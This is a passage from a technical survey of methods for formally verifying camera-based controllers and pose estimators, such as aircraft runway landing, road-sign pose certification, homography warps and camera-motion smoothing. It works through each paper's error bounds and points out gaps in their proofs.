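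The requirement is also weak because its only unsafe state has the aircraft 800 m along the runway axis, at an altitude of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). A flight that passes one metre from this point counts as safe, although the machine treats the whole cell as unsafe. SAT4J checked paths of up to 20 steps, which is 2 seconds or 50 m of flight, while the illustrated landing takes 100 seconds. This limit was avoidable because the machine has only 4,096 states, so an ordinary graph search can find every cell it reaches after any number of steps.

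The experiment does not test the requirement that the aircraft eventually touch down with zero pitch, and this kind of state machine could hardly prove it. The image changes so little in a tenth of a second that most cells have a transition back to themselves, so the machine allows paths in which the aircraft stays in one cell forever and never lands.

### How far the transitions reach

For this aircraft, Santa Cruz and Shoukry give the growth functions

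$$\beta = \sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + r_3^2}\;e^{\tau},\qquad \gamma = \sqrt{V(e^{2\tau}-1)}\;\mu$$

where $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are the differences in the three coordinates. They set the cell size $\varepsilon$ to 1 and define it as a radius, but 4,096 cells on this grid are 1 unit wide and so have a radius of 0.5. The spread under each reading is as follows.

| Cell radius | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ at $\mu$ = 0.1 | $\gamma$ at $\mu$ = 1.1 | Total at $\mu$ = 0.1 | Total at $\mu$ = 1.1 |
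|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 |

The grid is 16 cells wide, so with a spread of 8 in every direction, a cell in the middle has transitions to the entire grid, and a cell in the corner can reach every other cell in about two steps. Even the smallest total, 2.9, lets the machine cross the grid in five steps. A real aircraft's view changes far less. With a focal length of 40 pixels, flying level at an altitude of 30 m from 200 m to 197.5 m before the runway moves the near end of an edge by less than a tenth of a pixel.

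A machine with so many transitions should reach any unsafe cell within 20 steps and fail the check even at $\mu$ = 0.1, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that it passed. This may be because the unsafe state has no cell. By the paper's camera formulas, when an aircraft is 800 m from the runway and 200 m up, the near end of each runway edge appears 400 × 200 / 800 = 100 mm above or below the centre of the sensor, and the far end appears further out. The sensor would have to be at least 20 cm tall to record either. The paper doesn't give the sensor's size, but a full-frame photographic sensor measures 24 by 36 mm. Any three of the four end-point coordinates include at least one row number, so with a sensor of ordinary size the unsafe state would lie outside the grid, and no path could reach it whatever the controller did. Alternatively, Santa Cruz and Shoukry may have widened the transitions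 by less than their formulas give.

The units of these formulas are also unclear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive them from distances between aircraft states, which mix metres and radians, but measure the cells in pixels. In aircraft units, $\gamma$ is far too large. By the equations of motion, a difference of 1.1 rad/s in the command changes the next pitch by 0.11 radians and doesn't change the next position, while $\gamma$ allows a difference of 2.6. In pixels, $\gamma$ can be too small. A 400 mm lens on a sensor 36 mm wide has a focal length of 178 pixels at this resolution, so 0.11 radians of pitch shifts the image by about 20 pixels, more than its full height and well over the total spread of 8. The machine would then lack transitions that the aircraft can make, and the proof would be unsound. A correct bound in pixels must account for how much the projection magnifies differences in pitch,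 altitude and distance.

Zamani and colleagues say that their growth functions enclose the reachable states less tightly than some other methods, and suggest substituting tighter ones. That would be easy here, because the equations of motion contain only a sine, a cosine, additions and multiplications by constants. Geng and colleagues compute this kind of enclosure directly with their learned camera model. They bound the command over a box of states, then pass the box and the command bounds through the dynamics with interval arithmetic, which requires neither growth functions nor a guessed tolerance.

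### Stated limits and later work

Santa Cruz and Shoukry name three limits of their work. The camera model is piecewise linear, the images contain no noise, and the computation grows with the number of pixels, so larger images need more compact machines. They planned to add uncertainty about the camera and the environment, scenes more complex than straight lines, and disturbances such as wind.

Their later papers pursue some of these aims for a different problem, estimating the aircraft's position from an image. The 2023 system reuses the runway network and the division into cells, and tolerates other objects in the picture under certain conditions. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) allows uncertain camera parameters and a limited number of wrong pixels. A certified position estimate can support a closed-loop proof, but these papers do not prove anything about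 a whole landing.

Other researchers have changed how the proof handles successive time steps. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues choose regions in which the camera records exactly the same image, so the command is constant within each region and no tolerance is needed. The finite machine also discards the aircraft's position within its cell at every step, so small errors can accumulate into large jumps. Cai and colleagues avoid this with an unrolling method that bounds several steps at once.

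Akinwande and colleagues combine unrolling with four other techniques. They first simulate many flights from each cell to find real failures. For the remaining cells, they compute forward bounds and split any cells still undecided. Where splitting is not enough, they unroll several steps. Finally, they work backwards from the unsafe states to show that the aircraft cannot reach them in the time left. On a greyscale emergency-braking benchmark with a learned image generator as the camera, this method settled the entire state space, whereas the previous best verifier had left 38% of it undecided. They still describe verifying vision-based systems as "largely open".

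*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers a wider landing problem, with six state variables, including yaw and speed, and varying environmental conditions. It runs the actual code of a vision-based position estimator in simulation and, according to Mitra and colleagues, identifies ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which landing is safe. However, it has no geometric camera model and relies on a rule fitted to sampled data, as Hsieh and colleagues do.

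## Certifying pose estimators from the known shape of a marking

Many vision-based controllers combine a pose estimator, which calculates the camera's position and orientation from an image, with an ordinary control law that acts on the estimate. If the estimator's error never exceeds a known bound, a proof about the vehicle's motion can use that bound instead of the images. Santa Cruz and colleagues derive such a bound for a camera viewing a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or the painted markings at the start of a runway.

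Their method depends on a camera model, but Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues did not use one in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. They checked a Boeing network that finds 16 key points of a runway, such as its corners, in a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels. A standard solver then calculates the aircraft's pose from those points. For 16 of 20 test images, they proved that the points stay in place when the brightness shifts by up to 0.05. When every pixel could vary independently by 0.001, they found counterexamples for eight of the 20 images and ran out of time on the other 12. Proofs for all 20 images would show only that the network's answer is stable near those images, not that it is correct.

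### Drawing a flat target from polygons

Santa Cruz and colleagues model the scene as a list of convex polygons in one plane. Their geometric generative model renders these polygons using fixed weights determined by the polygons' corners and the camera's focal length and resolution. All six pose coordinates can vary, three for position and three for rotation.

The renderer first projects every corner with the pinhole formula. Then, for each pixel and each edge of a polygon, it computes the same orientation value as the runway network, here called the cross product $C$, whose sign gives the pixel's side of the edge. A pixel inside a convex polygon lies on the same side of every edge, so all its cross products have the same sign. The renderer checks this by comparing two sums:

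$$\sum_i |C_i| = \Big|\sum_i C_i\Big|$$

Suppose a runway stripe appears as a rectangle with corners (10, 10), (14, 10), (14, 20) and (10, 20). For the pixel at (12, 15), all four cross products are 20, so their absolute values and their signed values both sum to 80, and the pixel is lit. For the pixel at (15, 15), just outside the right edge, the cross products are 20, −10, 20 and 50. Their absolute values sum to 100 but their signed values still sum to 80, so the pixel is dark. The signed sum is the same for every pixel because it is twice the area of the rectangle.

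A threshold turns the result into a 1 or a 0. Boolean operations then combine the polygons: OR joins separate stripes, and XOR keeps the pixels that lie in exactly one of two polygons, which can cut the hole in a digit 0. The experiments use a triangular slow-vehicle sign, made of two polygons with nine corners, and a set of runway markings with 19 polygons and 76 corners. Rendering one 640 by 480 pixel image takes 3.5 ms for the sign and 31 ms for the markings.

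Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional renderer could produce the same images. Their renderer is not a ReLU network because it contains sines, cosines, products of unknown coordinates and a hard threshold. They evaluate it at many sample poses instead of passing bounds through it. It also tests a single point per pixel, whereas a real pixel collects light over its whole area, so a stripe narrower than the spacing between test points can vanish from the rendered image. When they compared rendered and real images of the sign, the corners were up to about three pixels apart at full resolution.

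### From a grid of test poses to an error bound

Let $D(\xi)$ be the rendered image at pose $\xi$, and let $E$ be the estimator, a neural network trained on rendered images. Santa Cruz and colleagues run the estimator at every pose on a regular grid and record the largest error, $\varepsilon$. They then extend the result to the poses in between. If every pose $\xi$ lies within a distance $\eta$ of some grid pose $\xi'$, the error at $\xi$ has three parts:

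$$\|E(D(\xi)) - \xi\| \le \|E(D(\xi)) - E(D(\xi'))\| + \|E(D(\xi')) - \xi'\| + \|\xi' - \xi\|$$

The second part is at most $\varepsilon$ and the third at most $\eta$. The first is the difference between the estimates for two neighbouring images. Santa Cruz and colleagues bound it with two Lipschitz constants. $L_{dec}$ is the most the image can change per unit change in pose, and $L_{enc}$ is the most the estimate can change per unit change in the image. The first part is then at most $L_{dec}L_{enc}\,\eta$, and the total is at most $\eta(L_{dec}L_{enc} + 1) + \varepsilon$.

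Their theorem has an extra term:

$$\text{error} \le (\delta + \eta)(L_{dec}L_{enc} + 1) + \varepsilon$$

A target is $\delta$-identifiable if any two poses that produce the same image are at most $\delta$ apart. An estimator gives the same estimate for both poses, so its error for at least one of them is at least half the distance between them. Symmetry makes $\delta$ large. The slow-vehicle sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so Santa Cruz and colleagues restrict the range of rotations. But the derivation above does not use $\delta$, and adding it only loosens the bound, because the other terms already include any error that arises when two distant poses share an image.

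Pixel noise adds one more term. The distance between two binary images is the square root of the number of pixels that differ, so noise that flips up to $n$ pixels can move the estimate by up to a further $L_{enc}\sqrt{n}$. This holds wherever the flipped pixels are, even if they cluster along the edge of the sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues don't give a value for $n$. Ladner and colleagues, in *Perception with Guarantees*, allow for 3,072 flipped pixels, or 1% of the image, in raw pictures of the same kind of sign. That many would add about $55\,L_{enc}$.

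### What the bounds come to

The camera has a focal length of 533 pixels. The sign measures 356 by 406 mm and is 0.35 to 1.5 m away, while the scaled-down runway markings measure 0.3 by 0.1 m and are 1.2 to 4 m away. Both grids have steps of 50 mm and 5 degrees. Rendering the grids at the measured speeds takes about 1.5 hours for the sign and 50 hours for the markings.

| | Road sign | Runway markings |
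|---|---|---|
| Grid poses | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Largest grid error $\varepsilon$ | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| $L_{enc}$ | 0.165 | 0.398 |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Largest error if the estimate is always the centre of the pose range | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

For the runway markings, an estimator that always returned the centre of the pose range would have a better guarantee than the trained network. The network's median error is only 128 mm, but a worst-case bound depends on the few poses where it does badly. At 4 m, the markings cover at most 40 by 13 pixels, so the image contains little information about the pose. For the sign, the network's bound is about half the error of a constant estimate.

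Santa Cruz and colleagues report that all errors in a sample of 500,000 poses per target fell within the bounds. No other outcome was possible, because they drew those poses from the same grids they had used to find $\varepsilon$. The theorem is needed for the poses between grid points, which their tests on synthetic images do not include.

They also compared the network with classical solvers, which calculate the pose by matching known points on the target to points in the image. A pose counts as resolved if the estimate lies within the permitted range, and the error figures cover only resolved poses. The table compares the network with IPPE, a solver for flat targets, combined with RANSAC, which discards bad matches.

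| Target | Method | Resolved | Median position error | Median rotation error | Largest rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Certified network | 100% | 57.3 mm | 1.72° | 11.5° |
| Sign | IPPE + RANSAC | 83.7% | 3.7 mm | 0.71° | 66.5° |
| Markings | Certified network | 100% | 127.7 mm | 2.51° | 17.8° |
| Markings | IPPE + RANSAC | 89.4% | 22.9 mm | 0.87° | 23.1° |

The other point-based solvers resolved between 70% and 86% of the sign poses and between 49% and 94% of the runway poses. A fifth method, which decomposes the distortion of the target's plane, resolved 11% of the sign poses and none of the runway poses. The solvers confuse the sign's three symmetric orientations, and at a distance the runway stripes merge, leaving a median of 12 separate shapes instead of 19. The network avoids such large rotation errors but is less accurate on typical poses, where its position error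 for the sign is 15 times larger. This may be partly because Santa Cruz and colleagues clip its weights to between −0.05 and 0.05 to keep $L_{enc}$ small. The 100% figure means little by itself, since a constant answer would also resolve every pose.

### Gaps in the proof

The calculation sets $L_{dec} = 1$, but no finite Lipschitz constant exists for a binary image, because its pixels jump between 0 and 1 as the pose changes. A value of 1 is also too small for movements as large as a grid step. A 50 mm sideways step at 1 m moves an edge by 533 × 50 / 1,000 = 27 pixels. The sign is 190 pixels tall at that distance, and its left and right sides both move, so about 10,000 pixels flip. The distance between the two images is the square root of that count, about 100, which is twice the 50 that $L_{dec} = 1$ allows. The discrepancy is larger for rotation, where the constant allows a 5-degree turn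 to flip at most 25 pixels, but turning the sign that far in its own plane flips about 2,000.

The printed value of $L_{enc}$ cannot be right in millimetres either. Two images of 640 by 480 pixels differ by at most $\sqrt{307{,}200} \approx 554$, so with $L_{enc} = 0.165$ the position estimates for all possible images would lie within 92 mm of each other. The sign's distance from the camera varies by about a metre. Estimates that close together would be wrong by more than 400 mm at one end of that range, but the reported maximum error is 375 mm. Santa Cruz and colleagues use the same 0.165 for millimetres and for degrees, which suggests that they calculated it for rescaled outputs and did not convert it back.

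The position bound also leaves out rotation. The nearest grid pose usually differs from the true pose in both position and angle, and both differences change the image, but the calculation includes only the 50 mm step.

Santa Cruz and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero because no two poses on either grid produced the same image. But the grids only compare poses at least one grid step apart. At 1 m, one pixel covers 1.9 mm of the sign, so a small enough movement usually leaves the image unchanged, and they explain that a camera with finitely many pixels cannot give every pose its own image. The true $\delta$ is therefore greater than zero. The bound doesn't need $\delta$, so this mistake doesn't affect it, but the errors in the two Lipschitz constants leave the first part of the estimate without a valid limit.

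### Counting the pixels that can flip

A repair can replace $L_{dec}$ with a direct count. Let $F$ be the largest number of pixels that can differ between the image at any pose and the image at its nearest grid pose, and let $\rho$ be the largest distance between those poses. Then

$$\text{error} \le \varepsilon + \rho + L_{enc}\sqrt{F}$$

With 50 mm steps, $\rho$ is 43 mm for position, because the nearest grid pose is at most 25 mm away along each axis.

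$F$ can be computed by bounding each of the renderer's cross products, above and below, over the cell of poses around a grid pose. If all of a pixel's cross products for a polygon are positive throughout the cell, the pixel is always inside the polygon. If one is always positive and another always negative, the pixel is always outside. Any other pixel may flip and counts toward $F$. The count must cover changes in all six coordinates. For the sign at 1 m it is roughly 10,000, which makes the last term $100\,L_{enc}$.

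If the printed $L_{enc}$ were right, that term would be 17 mm instead of 8 mm, and the repair would make almost no difference at this distance. But if, for example, one unit of the network's output stood for 1 m, the constant would be 165 mm and the term would be 16.5 m.

Refining the grid reduces the term only slowly. The number of flipped pixels shrinks in proportion to the step size, so the distance between images shrinks with the square root of the step size. Halving the term therefore requires steps a quarter of the size, which in six dimensions means 4,096 times as many poses. The term never reaches zero, because a whole row of pixels can flip at once when an edge lines up with it.

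The other option is to replace the global constant $L_{enc}$ with bound propagation. For each cell, the verifier lets each pixel that may flip take any value from 0 to 1, fixes the rest, and bounds the estimator's output. This gives each cell its own error bound, but with 10,000 free pixels the bound would probably be loose, so this method also needs a finer grid.

Ladner and colleagues remove the trained estimator. They divide the pose range into boxes and enclose all the images each box can produce. They replace the sines and cosines with straight lines plus an error margin and carry the uncertainty through the projection, so that each corner of the target becomes a small region of the image. The hull of these regions contains every pixel the target may light. When a camera image arrives, they discard the boxes whose enclosures do not contain its lit pixels. They then use the lit pixels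 near each corner to rule out more poses in the remaining boxes. The method returns a set of poses rather than a single estimate, so it does not use $\varepsilon$ or $L_{enc}$.

This set contained the true pose for all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign. On average, it took up 5.5% of the pose range's volume for raw images and 1.2% after basic noise removal. Because a pose has six dimensions, a box with 1.2% of the volume can still span 48% of the range along every axis, which here means nearly half a metre sideways. Each image took two to three seconds to process. The guarantee assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges. The printed test for discarding boxes also makes no allowance for stray lit pixels, any one of which could cause it to discard the true pose. The program presumably allows for them, since it handled the noisy images.

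### Masks for scenes with other objects

So far the target has been the only object in view. To handle other objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the pose range into cells and build a mask for each cell. The mask contains every pixel that the target can light from at least one pose in the cell. Multiplying the camera image by the mask removes everything outside it. A detector then checks whether what remains could be an image of the target from a pose in that cell.

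This works only if the mask for the true cell excludes nearly all the clutter. The bounded-clutter assumption is that any clutter left inside that mask lights no more pixels than the noise budget allows. If it lights none, the theorem guarantees exactly one pose, with the error bound given above. If it lights a few, the theorem guarantees only a list of candidate poses, at least one of which is within the noise-adjusted bound. A mask has to be wider than the target. Moving the camera 100 mm sideways at a distance of 1.7 m shifts the image by 31 pixels, so a cell 100 mm wide needs about 31 pixels of clear space around the marking. The assumption also counts only clutter that lights pixels. An object in front of the target turns pixels off, and the noise budget must cover those too.

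The guarantee of a unique pose fails at the borders between cells. It requires that no image from one cell, after masking, could have come from another. But two poses just on either side of a border usually produce the same image, so the detector can report both cells. A safe system would keep every matching cell, as Ladner and colleagues do.

Santa Cruz and colleagues build the masks by sampling poses and combining the images. They choose the step so that neighbouring images should differ by less than one pixel and therefore be identical, but this again relies on $L_{dec}$ being finite. The mask will omit any pixel that lights up only between two samples. Their detector samples in the same way within the certified error radius. With $L_{dec} = 1$, the steps must be under 1 mm and 1 degree. Covering the sign's full six-dimensional range would then take on the order of ten trillion renderings,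 or about a thousand years at 3.5 ms each.

The 2023 system of Santa Cruz and Shoukry handled only the two edges of a runway and four pose coordinates, but it computed more of its guarantee. It found its masks by bounding the runway network's output over a whole cell, without sampling. A second filter used the Hough transform, which describes a line by its angle and its distance from the image origin, to check that the masked image contained a line the cell could produce. If the trained estimator's output lay outside the matching cell, the system replaced it with the centre of the cell, so the error bound didn't depend on the estimator's accuracy. Two points in a cell of radius $r$ differ by at most $2r$ in each of four image coordinates, so they are at most $4r$ apart. Multiplying this distance by a Lipschitz constant for the conversion from image coordinates back to pose bounds the pose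 error. The conversion can have such a constant because it is smooth away from ambiguous positions.

The 2026 version extends the method to filled shapes and all six coordinates, but it replaces the computed masks with sampled ones. It also corrects the mask formula printed in 2023, which multiplies all the images from a cell and so keeps only the pixels lit in every image. The argument works only if the mask keeps every pixel lit in at least one image, as it does under the 2026 formula.

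Both papers report a test with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The camera's height and distance each varied by only 0.2 m and its pitch by 0.2 radians, and 27 cells covered this range. The camera recorded 1,320 frames of a small runway target among other objects. Santa Cruz and colleagues show 12 of these frames with the clutter removed, and the errors are within the certified bound of 2,033 mm. That bound is about ten times the width of the range, so almost any answer would have satisfied it. In 2023, Santa Cruz and Shoukry reported errors of 0.078 and 0.045 for two frames, while always answering the centre of the range would give an error of at most 0.17. In that test they chose the cell with the smallest mismatch, although their theorem requires an exact match.

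### Using a pose bound in a closed-loop proof

Suppose an estimator had a valid error bound $r$. The control law $\pi$ receives an estimate $\hat{x}$ somewhere within $r$ of the true state $x$, so from a set of states $X_t$ the vehicle can reach

$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(\hat{x})) \;:\; x \in X_t,\ \|\hat{x} - x\| \le r \,\}$$

The verifier over-approximates this set step by step, as before, but $r$ now replaces the camera, the renderer and the network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) models the loop this way, with the worst possible estimation error and disturbance at every moment.

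For example, suppose an aircraft is $d$ metres from the runway centreline and the control law moves it back by 0.4 times its estimated offset at each step. If the estimation error is at most $r$, the next offset is at most $0.6|d| + 0.4r$ in size. An aircraft that starts within $r$ of the centreline therefore stays within $r$, and one that starts further away approaches that range. This guarantee is useful only if $r$ is small. For the scaled-down runway markings, the claimed error bound is nearly seven times the length of the markings. Enlarging the scene and all distances by the same factor leaves a pinhole image unchanged, so the ratio would be the same for a full-size runway.

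A bound that varies with the pose would be more useful than a single worst-case bound. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions of low and high perception error and enlarges the reachable set by a different amount in each. Its bounds come from sampled data and hold with high confidence rather than certainty. The repaired calculation above could give a deterministic bound for each cell.

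The verifier can also use the motion model to narrow the range of possible poses. It predicts which states the vehicle could have reached since the last image and keeps only those consistent with the new one. Both Santa Cruz et al. and Ladner et al. suggest this, but neither group carries it out. The result is sound only if the bound holds at every pose the vehicle can reach, including poses where part of the target is outside the image. The theorem does not cover those poses.

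The proof must also account for the age of the image. Santa Cruz and colleagues use an event camera, collecting events over 100 ms windows and averaging ten windows to make one binary image, which can therefore span up to a second. The landing aircraft of the earlier sections flies 25 m in one second.

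## Camera motions that can be modelled as warps of one image

The renderers described so far need the position of every line or polygon in view. Those positions are unnecessary if the camera only turns, or if everything in view lies in one plane, because a formula can then compute the new image by moving the pixels of the old one. The old image, with any grass, dirt and shadows in it, serves as the scene model.

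### Turning the camera and viewing a plane

*Homographies*, a chapter of an MIT computer vision textbook, derives both cases. Write a pixel as $p = (u, v, 1)$ and collect the focal length and image centre in a matrix $K$, so that the pinhole formula becomes $Z\,p = K P$:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} F & 0 & u_0 \\ 0 & -F & v_0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A pixel determines the point $P$ behind it except for its depth, since $P = Z K^{-1} p$. If the camera turns by $R$, the point's coordinates become $RP$ and it appears at

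$$p' \propto K R K^{-1}\, p$$

The sign $\propto$ means that we divide the result by its third component, which cancels the depth $Z$. A 3 by 3 matrix used in this way is called a homography.

If the camera also moves by $q$, the coordinates become $R(P - q)$ and $Z$ no longer cancels. But suppose that every visible point lies in a plane at distance $d$ from the camera, measured along the plane's unit normal $n$. Then $n^\top P = d$, so we can replace $q$ with $q\,n^\top P/d$, which gives

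$$p' \propto K\Big(R - \frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\Big)K^{-1}\, p,\qquad t = Rq$$

Here the normal $n$ points from the camera towards the plane. If it pointed the other way, the minus sign would become a plus, according to OpenCV's tutorial.

With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point near the image centre moves by the following number of pixels:

| Camera movement | Point 1 m away | Point 10 m away | Point 100 m away |
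|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 1° | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Sideways step of 0.1 m | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

For flat ground, the camera's height determines the distance to each ground point in the image. If a level camera 1.5 m above a road moves 0.1 m to the right, a road point 100 pixels below the horizon moves 100 × 0.1 / 1.5 = 6.7 pixels to the left, and one 10 pixels below the horizon moves 0.67 pixels.

The rotation formula requires the camera to turn about the optical centre of its lens. If the camera is mounted 1 m ahead of the point about which a vehicle turns, a turn of 1 degree also moves the camera 1.7 cm sideways. This shifts a point 10 m away by a further 0.9 pixels in the image, and a point 1 m away by a further 8.7 pixels, as much as the rotation itself does.

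### Bounding the pixels of a warped image

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) turns these formulas into bounds for a network verifier. The method applies the inverse warp to each pixel of the new image to find its source in the old one. The source usually falls between pixels, so the method blends the four nearest values. This makes the pixel's value a continuous function of the camera's movement, with a finite Lipschitz constant, unlike pixel values in the binary images of the earlier methods. The verifier needs straight lines above and below that function.

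Suppose a camera turn of up to 0.23 degrees shifts the image by $s$ pixels, where $s$ lies between 0 and 2. A pixel and its neighbour are black (0), and the next pixel along is white (1). As the white moves towards the first pixel, that pixel's value is $\max(0, s-1)$. To bound this value from below, Durand and colleagues first fit a line to sampled values. If the only samples are at $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, the line is $s/2$, which is too high at $s = 1$. The line exceeds the pixel's value by $s/2 - \max(0, s-1)$. This excess is zero at both samples and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of $s$, so it cannot be more than 0.5 between them. Lowering the line by 0.5 therefore gives $(s-1)/2$, a valid lower bound over the whole range. When the line would have to be lowered too far, they split the range and sample again.

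They tested a classifier used to inform a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify 16% of test images for movements of 10 cm and only 1% for turns of 1 degree. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the certified share was 76% for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10 degrees. They chose a focal length that made these angles reasonable, because the digit images have no real camera. They certified no images for the traffic-sign networks, although 178 of those queries timed out.

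The translation results depend on choosing the right plane. In the benchmark tests, a sideways step shears the image, which is correct for a picture lying on the ground below a level camera. An upright traffic sign facing the camera would shift without shearing. The ground formula also moves everything above the horizon in the wrong direction. In the road example, a cloud that is 100 pixels above the horizon moves right by 6.7 pixels, when a real cloud would stay still. The printed coordinates for the sideways step wrongly divide the image centre by the focal length, while the matrix divides it by the camera's height. If the code repeats this error, the Lipschitz constants are wrong and the bounds may be unsound.

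### Moving objects in front of a fixed camera

Durand and colleagues certify single images, while Estornell and colleagues use warps in a closed loop, but with a fixed camera. Their three simulated tasks, from the Gym collection, show a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and Acrobot, an arm with two links. The state determines a separate warp for each moving part. For Acrobot, the picture of the first link turns by its joint angle $\theta_1$. The picture of the second turns by $\theta_2$ and moves to the end of the first, at $(r\cos\theta_1, r\sin\theta_1)$, where $r$ is the link's length in pixels. The set of views contains every image that these warps produce for a range of states, such as $\theta_1$ from 45 to 50 degrees and $\theta_2$ from 10 to 13 degrees.

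Each part $i$ has a picture $Y_i$ and a mask $\alpha_i$, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. After warping each picture and mask, Estornell and colleagues layer the parts over the background $Y_0$:

$$Y = Y_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i Y_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Parts drawn later hide those drawn earlier. DeepG, an existing tool that also samples and then corrects its bounds, bounds each warped picture and mask above and below by linear functions of the warp's parameters. The products in the formula must then be bounded separately. For example, where two black links cross a white background, the pixel's value is $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$. If both masks can take any value from 0 to 1, valid linear lower and upper bounds are $1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ and $1-\alpha_1$. When both masks are 0.5, these bounds are 0 and 0.5, while the true value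 is 0.25.

A modified version of CROWN passes the pixel bounds through the controller and returns a range of commands. The dynamics map this range and the box of current states to a box of next states, and the process repeats. This method does not record which command belongs to which state, so the boxes grow larger than they need to, as in the earlier centreline example.

Bounding the warp parameters with a box also adds impossible images. For $\theta_1$ between 45 and 50 degrees, the box for the end of the first link includes points about 4% too close to the pivot and 4% too far from it, so some images show the second link detached from the first. The resulting bounds are still sound, but they are looser because they also cover these images.

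Estornell and colleagues trained a six-layer controller for each task and image size. The largest images were 100 by 100 colour pixels, or 30,000 inputs. The table shows the time in seconds needed to bound the images for one time step.

| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
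| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The reachable boxes stayed useful for several steps, but the gap between them and the simulated states grew with time. For Acrobot, the gap grew fastest with the largest images. Each image size had its own controller, so the cause may be the images or a more erratic controller. None of the experiments checks a safety requirement.

The proof also assumes that the controller receives exactly these layered images. Gym redraws the parts for each state instead of rotating stored pictures, so pixel values along the parts' edges can differ. Estornell and colleagues do not report comparing the two kinds of image.

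The layering formula could represent a moving camera if every object were a flat cut-out with its own plane warp. Durand and colleagues' bounds could then replace DeepG's, which cover only two-dimensional warps, but neither group tries this.

### Certificates from a known point cloud

A point cloud can supply the depths when a scene is not flat. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated rooms, each with one object on a table, recorded as coloured points 2.5 mm apart. The method projects the points with the pinhole formula and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it, so near surfaces hide far ones correctly as long as the cloud is complete. Its aim is to certify that a classifier names the object correctly wherever the camera moves within a small range.

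They use randomized smoothing, which *TSS* (2020) had already applied to image transformations such as rotation. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely answer over images from random camera positions around the current one. If the positions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ along one axis, the answer cannot change for movements smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

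where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning answer's probability, $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 0.1 m and $p_B = 1 - p_A$, a range of 0.1 m requires $p_A$ to be above 84%. Moving the centre of a normal distribution by one standard deviation can reduce a probability of 84% to 50% at worst, so the winner keeps its majority.

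This guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Hu and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 random positions with 99% confidence. They certified 98 of 120 test images (81.7%) for movements of up to 0.1 m along the viewing direction, and about one of those certificates could be false. Over a landing with 1,000 images, 99% confidence per image gives no useful overall guarantee. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require 99.999% confidence for each image.

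The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still be wrong when given one ordinary image. To use the smoothed version, a robot has to collect images from many positions around its own. Hu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, using ten such positions per decision, but did not compute certificates. Accuracy under the worst of ten camera movements rose by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis.

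*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds the random noise to the pixels instead, so the robot needs only one image. The certificate must then cover the camera's movement separately. The method samples poses across the range of movement so finely that each pixel changes at most once between neighbouring samples. In an image taken between two sample poses, every pixel therefore matches one neighbour's image or the other's. If the neighbours' images are a distance $D$ apart, the squared distances from the in-between image to each of them add up to $D^2$, so it lies within $D/\sqrt{2}$ of at least one. The certificate holds if the smoothed answer at every sample pose is stable over that distance.

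For movements of up to 10 mm either way, this took 3,500 projected images, one about every 6 micrometres. It certified 39% of test images with a denoising network and 22% without one. The paper's headline figure of 80% is the ratio of that 39% to the 49% that the earlier camera-motion smoothing certified in the same test.

In *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023) replace random sampling with linear bounds on each pixel, because statistical methods can issue false certificates. They report that this takes less computation than smoothing when the range of movement is small.

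All three papers certify that a label stays the same. A steering controller must change its command as the vehicle moves, so a closed-loop proof needs bounds on that change. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this line of work to the actions of robot policies, again with probabilistic guarantees.

### Surfaces missing from the original image

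Even when the camera only turns, parts of the scene that the original image doesn't show enter at the edge of the picture. With a focal length of 500 pixels and an image 500 pixels wide, a turn of 1 degree uncovers a strip about 11 pixels wide at one side. Durand and colleagues fill such strips with invented values. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees on a set of small photographs, they certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% with a mirrored copy of the picture. A sound method could let the unknown pixels take any colour, or start from a wider photograph and crop it.

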